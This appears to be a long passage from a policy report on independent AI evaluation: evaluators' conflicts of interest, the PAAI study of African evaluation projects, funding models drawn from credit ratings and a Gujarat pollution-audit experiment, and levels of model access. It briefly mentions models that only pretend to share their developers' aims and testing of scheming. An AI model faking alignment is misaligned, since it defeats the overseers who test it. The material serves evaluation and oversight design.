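That post opens with a fable about a brother and sister who start an AI company, with their father as an investor. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, plus equity. He worries that he would lose both the job and any future evaluations if his report were harsh, so he writes a kind one. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific prompt in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

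The wording of AEF-1 supports the complaint about past and future jobs. Its employment question contains the word "simultaneously", so an evaluator who left the company last month, or who hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. Medical and scientific journals normally look further back. *PNAS*, for example, treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before submission.

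Bak-Coleman gives three cases. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and later co-wrote Transluce's report on mental health behaviour, which evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the earlier job. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist still had "No" beside the employment question.

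Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures page for the job talks, so METR had not hidden them. Its practice of disclosing conflicts it can't mitigate worked better than the checklist did. Still, a reader who learns of such talks can only guess how far to discount the findings. A better rule would remove people from an evaluation as soon as they start discussing a job with the company.

The complaint about competitors is accurate about the text but matters less in practice. Section 2.2 forbids control by the company under test but doesn't mention its rivals, so OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator of Anthropic. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI named it as an outside assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in it in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman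 acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and a small investor usually has none. American heart specialists handle such cases sensibly by letting guideline panel members with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

Bak-Coleman is about half right about family and friends. Read literally, the general duty to disclose potential conflicts would cover a sister's shares. But people filling in a checklist tend to answer the questions on it, and without a specific prompt the evaluator has to think of the sister and decide that she is relevant. By contrast, Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, requires staff who investigate grants to list family, romantic partners, close friends, sources of financial support, past employers and professional mentors wherever a conflict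 could arise, and to update the list at least once a year.

Evaluators' hope of future access is the most serious of these problems, and a disclosure form can't fix it. As Adan and colleagues point out, AEF-1 concerns whether a specific evaluation met minimum conditions. An evaluator may have full access and editorial control for one evaluation and still soften its report to be invited back. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, METR acknowledges that it "made efforts not to invite salient comparisons between companies" on capabilities or safety. METR stands by its conclusions despite this and other limitations, and nothing suggests that they are false. But a government or customer choosing between developers would want those comparisons.

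Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A general duty of disclosure is of little help, because the evaluator may not know what its donors own. Gyges gives the example of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the main charitable funder of work on AI, whose own principal funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. According to Gyges, METR has mostly cut its ties to Coefficient Giving, but it recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits that this can't be proved.

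Evaluators disagree about which donors to accept. Unlike METR, Brundage's auditing institute, AVERI, has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* quotes Brundage defending these donors as people "who know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true of them, but an outsider can't tell a worried engineer from one who wants a friendly auditor. METR's ban on such donations avoids that problem, but it doesn't cover investors, who may have far more money at stake than any engineer.

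These cases show that if an evaluator had changed a finding, the rules would often fail to reveal why. None of them shows that an evaluator did so. Bak-Coleman also notes that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI, although medicine has been dealing with industry money for decades. The conflict policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is about a page long. A new body could start from it and add questions about free tokens, job talks and the hope of future access.

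### A small social world

Written rules can cover ties that people can list, but a harder problem is that many safety evaluators and laboratory staff belong to the same social and intellectual circle. In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of the companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it were held to the legal standard for accountants.

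The same names also recur across the evaluators. Bak-Coleman notes that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was earlier a founding adviser at Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Bak-Coleman also says that many of the Forum's members grew on money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it will do the most good. The government institute has ties to the evaluators too, since METR lists it among its donors. Some of the criticism comes from insiders. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by a self-described member of the AI safety community, argues that the community's flagship project has ended up helping the AI companies.

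The evaluators reasonably answer that the people who understand frontier models are mostly those who build them or could have built them. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains that METR has to keep up with frontier research and so must compete directly with the labs for staff, but concedes that it is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Anthropic likewise wants evaluators who know how tests can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. An evaluator with no personal ties to the industry might also lack staff who could detect this.

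Evaluators who share a social circle with AI developers aren't always lenient. METR's stated mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, and someone who joins because they think humanity could lose control of these systems has a strong motive to find fault with them. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that fear outweighs the leniency that friendship might encourage.

For social harms, the outlook that testers share with laboratory staff matters more than their friendships with them. People who came to the field because they feared a loss of control over AI are unlikely to ask whether a chatbot is so comforting that a teenager stops talking to anyone else. Kalkar and colleagues warn of "ideological capture" as well as capture by industry. Recusing testers who have friends at the laboratories would not prevent ideological capture, because their replacements would probably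 have the same worries, so a body that wants to test for other harms has to hire people with other concerns.

### Who belongs on a social-harm team

In its letter, the Forum asks companies to bring in several evaluators with differing viewpoints and areas of expertise, but also asks that each have deep technical expertise relevant to the risk. That could exclude a charity that supports suicidal teenagers, unless knowing how those teenagers talk counts as technical expertise. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* takes a broader view, arguing that finding flaws in AI systems often requires lawyers, doctors and people from around the world. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* similarly supports outside evaluation partly because it brings in perspectives that better reflect how people use AI.

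For the teenage-user case, a team of six and a paid panel might be enough to start with (the numbers are illustrative). A psychiatrist who treats adolescents would define a harmful reply and decide the hard cases. A social scientist would decide how to sample conversations and check whether different graders reach the same verdict. Someone who has answered calls on a crisis line would know how young people hint at self-harm before they admit to it. Two engineers would run the conversations and keep the records, and a director would deal with the developer and the press. The panel would be made up of young adults who were suicidal as teenagers and parents who have looked after a suicidal child.

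This team would have conflicts of interest that AEF-1 was probably not written to address. The psychiatrist may advise a company that sells a therapy app, which would gain if parents lost faith in general chatbots. It is unclear whether the app's maker counts as a "direct competitor" of the developer. The crisis line may receive donations from the developer, or extra calls when the chatbot refers users to it. A parent on the panel may be suing the developer.

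If the team excluded that parent, it would lose some of the knowledge it set up the panel to get. It could instead follow the heart specialists' rule and let the parent help define the harm and write realistic messages, but not grade the chatbot's replies. The psychiatrist could work under the same restriction or give up the advisory job. In either case, the final report should name the tie and describe what the person did and didn't decide.

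### Contributing without authority

Hiring a varied team doesn't guarantee that its members have a say in decisions. The November 2026 study by Adan and colleagues is the most careful look so far at how people can contribute a great deal to an evaluation without controlling it. Its framework, PAAI, stands for power, access, adequacy and independence. Access means the terms on which evaluators get resources, and adequacy means whether the evaluation is rigorous and fits its setting. Independence means whether evaluators can choose what to test, publish without restriction, continue from one model release to the next, and test aggressively without risking their access.

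Power has two parts in this framework. *Design authority* is control over what an evaluation tests and how. Some people set the evaluation's framework, including what counts as harm and how to score it, while others only contribute tasks, data or languages to it. *Infrastructure authority* is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the work requires. Evaluators counted as having it if they controlled these resources for the funded period and no provider could withdraw them at will. A charitable grant therefore counted as the evaluator's own resource, and free credits from a technology company counted as partial control.

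They searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, considered more than 200 sources, assessed 47 for eligibility and kept 12 projects. Three researchers coded every case separately and settled disagreements by discussion. The table groups the results by who held each kind of authority.

| Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Projects | Independence of African participants |
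|---|---|---|---|
| External | External | Multilingual safety test by the international network of government institutes | None |
| External | External | Studies of herbal medicine (Georgia Tech) and fetal ultrasound (Barcelona) | Not assessed, as no African author had a design or analysis role |
| Shared | External | Kenya's part in the network's test of AI agents | Minimal |
| African-led | External | Three language benchmarks: Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench | Partial |
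| African-led | Partial | Lelapa AI's language model InkubaLM | Partial |
| African-led | African-led | Sunbird AI (speech recognition) and SAfriSenti | High |
| African-led | None used | A critique of a medical benchmark and a review of AI in Rwandan higher education | Only for the critique and the review, as neither ran a model |

Design authority alone never produced more than partial independence. This result partly follows from the definition of independence, which includes being able to run and repeat tests and therefore requires infrastructure. Adan and colleagues acknowledge the overlap, describe the result as a pattern documented in a few cases, and make no statistical claim.

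The details of the cases are more persuasive. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for the ultrasound study, and ten African clinicians and researchers are listed as co-authors for collecting images, but none of them designed the evaluation or analysed the results. The study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, so a lack of expensive hardware does not explain this. The SAfriSenti team was highly independent, using its university's machines and some rented computing with no external funding, though its reliance on volunteers limited how much it could do.

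To check whether the pattern simply reflected African poverty, the researchers also coded the roles of all ten institutes in the network's three published joint tests, held between November 2024 and July 2025. This gave them 29 records, since the United States skipped the last test. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Canada, a rich country, was in much the same position as Kenya, with no documented role in running the models in any of the three tests.

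Kenya's role grew between the two tests. In the multilingual test, its institute annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the later test of AI agents, it built new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and its staff were credited as co-authors. But the lead institute ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with its own instruments. Four institutes outside the leadership contributed substantially to the design of that test, and only Kenya's did not run models. The records don't show whether Kenya chose this division of labour.

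This arrangement may also have made the results worse. The automated graders in the agent test were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute in the network, and Kenya did not control the scoring, so the people best placed to notice the errors had little say over the graders. Adan and colleagues do not go as far as blaming the errors on who held authority, and the records could not support that claim. Poor training data in those languages might explain the errors just as well.

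The study counts a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource. This is open to question because it treats donors as harmless, while Bak-Coleman and Gyges regard them as one of the main routes of influence. All 12 projects also depended on time-limited resources, and none documented a standing organisation with its own computing power, a permanent team and a mandate of several years. "High" independence in the table therefore applies only for the length of one project.

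Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test should have direct access to the models, lead at least one strand of the work and be free to publish. The teenage-user body could apply this by letting its panel of young adults run their own conversations with the chatbot, lead the work on what counts as discouraging someone from seeking help, and publish a dissent when they disagree with the grading. If they only write test messages, and the psychiatrist and engineers decide what counts as a failure, the panel is in the position Kenya was in.

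## Who pays for the tests

The psychiatrist, the engineers and the panel all need paying, and the obvious organisation to ask is the developer, which has plenty of money and would like to be able to say that outsiders have tested its chatbot. In this company-pays model, the developer both chooses and pays its tester. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors that the companies select. That overlooks the government institutes, but it fairly describes most commissioned work.

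Illinois law will also make the company under audit the auditor's client. From January 2028, the state will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

### How the company-pays model bends results

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors. Many investors judged the risk by a credit rating agency's grade, with AAA the safest, and the bank selling the security paid for that grade. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bank that couldn't get AAA from one agency would go to another. The strict agency lost the fee to its rival, so standards could fall even without bribery.

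The Los Angeles Times (2008) reported that Raymond McDaniel, chief executive of Moody's, one of the three big agencies, had told staff that Moody's refused to rate some securities while its competitors called everything investment grade. "No one cared because the machine just kept going," he said. Moody's own record was no better. Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs* reports that Standard & Poor's had rated nearly 10,000 collateralised debt obligations (securities built out of other debts) at the start of 2008, and that almost half lost their grade within the year. By December, more than 70% of the nearly 40,000 mortgage securities it had rated were in default or close to it. Brookings describes the figures for Moody's and Fitch as almost identical.

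The agencies instead said they had made an honest mistake. Deven Sharma, who ran Standard & Poor's, told Congress that virtually no one had anticipated what was happening. That is hard to accept, because a US Senate report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, found that analysts at both Moody's and Standard & Poor's had known about the growing risks for years. Accurate ratings would have discouraged buyers and cut the agencies' profits. *Rating agencies "sold their souls"* quotes Jerome Fons, a former Moody's economist, who put a large part of the blame on conflicts of interest.

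Statistical comparisons are better evidence than testimony from people with reputations to protect. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two. Strobl and Xia compared the grades that two credit rating agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, gave the same companies. The gap was wider when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged collateralised debt obligations more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side.

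An AI tester could skew a result without misreporting any replies. Suppose the chatbot in the teenage-user case fails mostly after the fortieth turn, and two firms offer to test it, one with 10-turn conversations and the other with 50-turn ones. The developer hires the first, which accurately reports a very low failure rate. The second firm sees that the shorter test won the contract and offers shorter conversations the next year.

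Testers come under more pressure when the company they test also pays them for other work. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books. Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client.

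### The Gujarat experiment

The best direct evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, the state has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its air and water, and sent a report to the state regulator.

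The formal rules were strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors for false reports. Even so, some auditors presumably weren't taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000.

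Duflo and three fellow economists, working with the regulator, took the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and put about half of them, at random, under a new system for 2009 and 2010. It changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
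3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

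The bonus rewarded accurate readings, whether high or low, so an auditor gained nothing by exaggerating a plant's pollution. This matters for AI, where a tester may also profit from alarming results.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers sent the same colleges to plants still under the old system to learn what its auditors had been missing. For airborne particles, the auditors had placed 73% of these plants in a narrow band just under the legal limit, but the colleges found only 19% there. The auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, and the colleges found 59%. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

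The new system cut those false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some false reporting remained, as auditors still put 39% of plants in the narrow band for particles, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Better auditors joining the new scheme can't fully explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once (nine in the first year and fifteen in the second), and the same firm reported higher pollution where the plant wasn't its client.

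Plants in the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Nearly all of the reduction came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's enforcement record explains this well. Moderately dirty plants had little to fear from an honest audit, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

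A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of the 0.21. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11. They give reasons for thinking the extreme readings were genuine, but the finding on false reports is firmer than this one. They also estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits, though they describe this estimate as tentative.

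Gujarat's regulator approved a reformed system in 2012 but did not put it into practice until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a research funder that had supported the experiment. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the new guidelines require random assignment.

### What the experiment can show for AI

The old Gujarat system already had certified auditors, limits on repeat business and severe penalties for cheating. Policymakers propose much the same safeguards for AI testers, but in Gujarat they were not enough while the plant could still pick its auditor. The researchers introduced four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them improved the audits. Comparisons that were not randomised give hints about two. Auditors' pollution readings rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when pay for accuracy began, and auditors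 under the old system became more accurate after a surprise back-check at one of their clients.

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that nobody should need a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors do better than those hired by the polluter, and that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small building works. The objection has some force against the study's novelty, but it is a weaker reason to ignore the result, because a new Illinois law has AI developers hire their own auditors.

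The size of the effect is another matter. In Gujarat, some auditors seem to have invented their readings. Nothing comparable has come to light at the established AI testers, so a better payment system would have less to correct. AI testing also lacks several things that the experiment depended on:

- *A quantity that somebody else can measure again.* A second laboratory can sample the same chimney. In the teenage-user case, a second body could regrade a random 20% of the saved conversations quite easily. Rerunning them is harder, because a chatbot may answer the same message differently each time, so the two bodies would have to compare failure rates. For a subject such as scheming, testers don't yet agree on what to measure.
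- *Plenty of interchangeable testers.* Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the first year. A lottery among the few organisations able to test a frontier model might hand a question about suicidal teenagers to specialists in cyberattack.
- *A regulator that acts on the results.* About a tenth of the plants had lost their water or electricity at least once in the year before the experiment. Without some equivalent, honest payment might produce truer reports about a chatbot that never improves.

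The plants didn't pay for the new system either. The researchers raised the money for the pool, so the experiment tested independent payment but not whether companies would accept a levy. It also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors over a longer period.

### Donations

A tester can avoid the company-pays model by relying on donations. METR, the main example, has raised large sums this way. In 2024, the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, raised about $38 million for joint work by METR and RAND, of which about $17 million went to METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR wrote in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. In August 2026, after six months of fundraising,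 METR announced $71 million in commitments, nearly five times the combined $15 million.

The money will pay for risk assessments, incident investigations, and studies of self-improving AI systems and of what AI agents can do unaided. METR's donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR's *Why donate?* says that a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy. An organisation with twenty donors can also keep working if one withdraws.

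Donors don't have their own products tested, although some may hold shares in a company that does. They mainly influence which subjects are tested. Everything on METR's list concerns severe risk, which is METR's mission and presumably what its donors wanted to support. A tester of hiring tools or companion chatbots has to find different donors or interest the same ones in another subject. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field, although METR's last six months suggest that it is not too small for METR.

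### Free computing

METR says developers give it "significant free tokens". A tester on a tight budget will find free use of a model hard to refuse, since it would otherwise pay the list price, and the developer loses little by providing it.

A tester should value the free computing at list price and publish that sum beside its cash income, so that readers can see what share of its budget came from the developer. It should also have a plan ready in case the credits stop. The teenage-user body could pay for its own access, since it can test through ordinary accounts.

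### Government budgets

Britain has shown that a state can afford a large testing body, but ministers can narrow its work, as they did when they removed bias from it. The Federation of American Scientists says recent Supreme Court rulings will make it harder for independent US agencies to provide neutral technical oversight and will expose them to more partisan influence. It therefore wants Congress to have agencies oversee private testers.

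A government can also pay outsiders to do the testing. The UK institute supports METR, and a health ministry could fund the teenage-user body in the same way, with a multi-year grant that doesn't depend on any one finding. The testers then wouldn't rely on the developer for money. This would work less well if the ministry had already bought the chatbot for its own hospitals.

### Fees

Fees need not bias a test if the payer doesn't choose the tester. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a "skilled person" review, in which an outside expert examines a financial firm. The firm always pays, but either the regulator or the firm may appoint the reviewer. Only appointment by the regulator removes the firm's temptation to look for a lenient reviewer. Kalkar and colleagues see these reviews as a model for extra checks on an AI system, though someone would first have to define how serious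 a concern must be to trigger one.

Drug review is a larger precedent. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials. A company can't take its application to a more lenient agency, and the FDA decides whether the drug reaches the market.

People who rely on a system could also pay to have it tested. A group of school districts might commission a study of the chatbot their pupils use, or a hospital chain might pay for tests of a diagnostic tool. This resembles the investor-paid ratings that Strobl and Xia studied, and the payer wants to hear bad news. But once one district has paid for a report and published it, every other district can read it for free, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. Keeping the report private would remove that reason, but parents would not see the results.

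### How a pooled levy would work

In a pooled levy, many companies pay into one fund, and the fund chooses and pays the testers. The idea is old. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. That association grew into the TÜV inspection bodies. Koivula and Tlaie use this history to argue for creating an AI testing fund before the first AI disaster. Existing arrangements and new proposals differ most in who chooses the testers.

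| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the tester or project | Main weakness as a model for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees US auditors | Public companies and broker-dealers, by law | Each company still hires its own auditor | The levy pays for supervision of auditors, not for the audits |
| "Skilled person" review in Britain | The firm under review | The regulator or the firm | It covers one firm at a time, after a worry has arisen |
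| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry | Committees independent of the sponsors | It funds research, not a finding on one company's product |
| Clearinghouse proposed by the Federation of American Scientists | Developers that opt in | A federal clearinghouse | Companies can stay out |
| Assessment fund proposed by Koivula and Tlaie | Leading AI companies, with some charitable money | The fund | The companies' own association would start it |
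| Pooled fund proposed by Kalkar and colleagues | Frontier developers by law, and later the organisations that use AI | A committee under a fund administrator | It needs new laws and institutions |

The first step is collecting the money, and the PCAOB shows that this can work on a large scale. Companies must pay it an "accounting support fee" or face legal action, and the US securities regulator approves its budget. Kalkar and colleagues propose copying this system for AI, with companies paying in advance and fees rising with the number of models, the size of any changes to them and the difficulty of the assessment.

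Koivula and Tlaie propose a simpler formula, 0.05% of what a company invests in general-purpose AI. In July 2025 they calculated that this would bring in about $10 million to $50 million from each leading company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. Spending has risen steeply since then, so the same rate would now raise more. But a developer that rents its computing instead of building data centres has much lower capital spending, so it would pay much less even if its models carried the same risks. Revenue or total computing used would be a fairer basis.

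Testers' independence depends on how the money is allocated. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, the money goes to a fund administrator that neither companies nor testers help govern, and the administrator divides it among five accounts. The largest pays for ordinary assessments. A protected reserve pays for repeat tests and incidents, and neither the companies nor the original tester can veto its use. The other three cover grants for shared methods and new testers, public reporting, and administration.

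Testers then bid for each assessment by submitting a plan. A committee with fixed terms and recusal rules first rejects technically inadequate plans and only then compares prices. If several testers qualify, the committee rotates the work among them or holds a competition. The developer may object that a tester has a conflict of interest or lacks the skill, but it can't request a different tester in the hope of a more favourable report. This process is less random than Gujarat's lottery, but probably better suited to a field where testers have very different expertise.

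The Health Effects Institute has one committee that handles research and another that reviews it. Both work independently of the sponsors and of each other, so the people who choose a study don't also judge its quality.

The last step is *payment*, which the administrator makes in stages, for example when the tester finishes collecting data, hands over evidence that others can inspect and delivers the final assessment. The administrator accepts the work based on whether qualified people followed the approved plan. The tester earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Gujarat also paid extra for accuracy, but an AI fund could do this only where a second team could repeat the work.

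These proposals are still designs, and the obvious weakness of the voluntary ones is that the company with the most to fear from a test has the best reason not to join. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' association, bring the founding members together and provide the first money, while an independent nonprofit runs the fund. That is the quickest way to start, but it also gives the companies a say in the fund's rules before anyone else joins.

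Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on the company's platforms, shows what a generous company can do when no law requires it. Meta put an initial $130 million for six years into an irrevocable trust, and trustees must consent before anyone ends a board member's contract. Meta can't take the money back after a decision it dislikes, but it can decline to add more, and Kalkar and colleagues note that the board depends entirely on Meta.

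### The money for social harms

Most of the new money is for severe risks. The Illinois audits concern catastrophic risk, and so do most American proposals for government-approved testers. Spending on tests for ethical and social harms is hard to total because the work is scattered among universities, newsrooms, charities and consultancies. Anthropic, itself an AI developer, is offering $5 million in grants for wellbeing evaluations, about 7% of what METR raised in six months.

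New York's rule on hiring tools created a paying market for bias audits. But the employer or the tool's vendor normally hires the auditor, so companies also pay for the tests in the one place where the law requires testing for discrimination.

Part of the funding gap between safety testing and testing for social harms is reasonable, because some tests for social harms are cheap. Testing a chatbot through an ordinary account costs less than spending weeks inside a developer, and *Gender Shades* did not need a large institution behind it. But these cheap tests only examine the system's outputs. Studying its effects on people, for example by following several hundred teenagers for six months, would cost far more, and donors interested in catastrophic risks are least likely to fund that kind of study.

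A levy could make the imbalance worse. If only frontier developers paid, and the law listed only catastrophic risks, the levy would fund more of what METR already does well. Kalkar and colleagues would eventually make organisations that use AI contribute too, which makes sense for harms that arise in hospitals, schools and hiring. The law would also have to reserve some of the money for testing for those harms. Otherwise a committee choosing between bioweapons and unfair job screening will nearly always find bioweapons more urgent.

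### A $3 million budget

The teenage-user body has grown from six staff to eight and wants to test the chatbot all year. Its budget might look like this (all figures are illustrative).

| Item | Cost per year | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Eight staff | $1.6 million | Pay, taxes and benefits, at $200,000 each |
| Expert graders | $0.6 million | 4,000 hours at $150 an hour |
| Computing | $0.3 million | Test conversations and automated first grading |
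| Legal advice and insurance | $0.3 million | Contracts, advice before publication, cover against lawsuits |
| Overhead | $0.2 million | Office, accounts and equipment |
| **Total** | **$3.0 million** | |

If a grader needs 20 minutes to read a long conversation, graders can complete 12,000 readings in 4,000 hours. With two graders per conversation, that covers 6,000 conversations. To support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the body needs about 3,000 conversations without a failure, so the budget is enough for two full rounds a year.

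Suppose the developer supplies 60% of this budget, or $1.8 million, and withdraws after a report it dislikes. The organisation has $1.2 million left, which is less than its wage bill. Legal costs, insurance and overhead still take $0.5 million, and keeping three of the eight staff takes another $0.6 million. The remaining $0.1 million would pay for grading about 1,000 conversations, a third of one round, with nothing left for computing. The organisation would still exist, but it couldn't test the claim it was founded to test. Its director can work this out before publishing the report, so the developer can exert pressure without making a threat.

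Suppose instead that ten companies each pay $0.3 million into a pool and the same developer leaves. The body still has $2.7 million. It can keep all its staff and drop one of the two grading rounds, or spend a reserve of $0.3 million and change nothing for a year. If the other nine companies make up the difference, each pays about $33,000 more. To cover the loss of the 60% funder for a year, the body would have needed a reserve of $1.8 million, more than seven months' spending.

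Assuming ten equal payers makes the pool look more secure than it may be. If contributions followed company size, the largest developer might supply 40% of the pool, which would lose $1.2 million if that developer left. A pool protects a tester from one angry company, but several could leave together if a report embarrassed the whole industry or the political mood changed. Only a legal duty to pay protects the tester from such a joint withdrawal.

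The pool can also become a single funder. A body that gets 90% of its income from one fund no longer depends on any particular developer, but it does depend on the committee that awards the next contract. No such fund exists yet for the teenage-user body, so for now it would do best with grants from several foundations, at least one of them outside the AI world, and a reserve large enough to keep it running if its largest funder leaves.

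## Levels of access and what each can reveal

The teenage-user body can afford as many test conversations as its graders can read, but only the developer can show it how the chatbot works and why it was built that way. With *black-box* access, testers can send a model messages and read its replies. With *grey-box* access they also see some of its inner workings, and with *white-box* access they see all of them and can retrain the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the model.

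### The public interface

An ordinary account shows testers what users get. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about a specific system and carries fewer risks than deeper access. A developer that knew the test messages could correct the system's answers to those messages and nothing else, so the paper goes too far in describing the results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. This risk is lower for testers who use ordinary accounts without telling the developer than for testers who work with the developer.

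This kind of access requires almost nothing from the developer, but it is a poor basis for testing dangerous capabilities. As Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), the product's safeguards hide what the model can do, limits on use may leave too few results for statistical analysis, and testers find problems only after the model has been released to the public. The safeguards are not a problem for the teenage-user body, because teenagers use the product with them in place. The limits on use could be a problem, because 3,000 conversations of 50 turns require 150,000 messages.

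### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too little for a rigorous audit. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so testers have to guess which ones matter and can miss rare failures. They also can't study the model separately from the filters around it, or see why it produces a given output. A system may pass a statistical test for discrimination and still reach its decisions through biased reasoning. Asking a language model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanation often doesn't match how it reached the answer. The developer therefore learns that something is wrong but not how to fix it. Casper and colleagues add that a weak audit can do harm by giving the public false confidence.

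Both sides of this argument have an interest in the outcome. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which would gain from deeper access. When Google lobbied the European Union in 2021, it said there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as auditing its inputs and outputs, than getting access to its source code.

How much the argument for white-box access matters depends on the claim being tested. No finite number of messages can prove that a model will never fail, so a tester who has to rule out help with a bioweapon, where one failure might be enough, should want to look inside the model. The claim about teenage users concerns a failure rate, and about 3,000 conversations without a failure would support it, provided they resemble real ones. White-box access wouldn't show testers how teenagers write. Casper and colleagues are right that it helps testers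 find and fix the causes of failures, for social harms as much as for weapons, but a black-box test is enough to show that a product treats its users badly.

### Early versions and reduced safeguards

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training. Testers who receive one before release can find a harm while the developer can still remove it. Providing this access takes staff time and may cause delays. Charnock and colleagues also point out that a model can change so much during a month of testing that the findings no longer apply to the released version. The teenage-user body would benefit from an early version, but it would have to repeat at least some of its test conversations after release.

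Testers can also ask for a model with fewer safeguards. When the normal version refuses to answer a question about pathogens, an outsider can't tell whether it could have answered. A "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, usually shows whether it could. Switching off the separate filters that screen messages shows how much of the protection they provide. This access is much riskier for the developer, because a dishonest tester or a thief would have a capable model without its protections.

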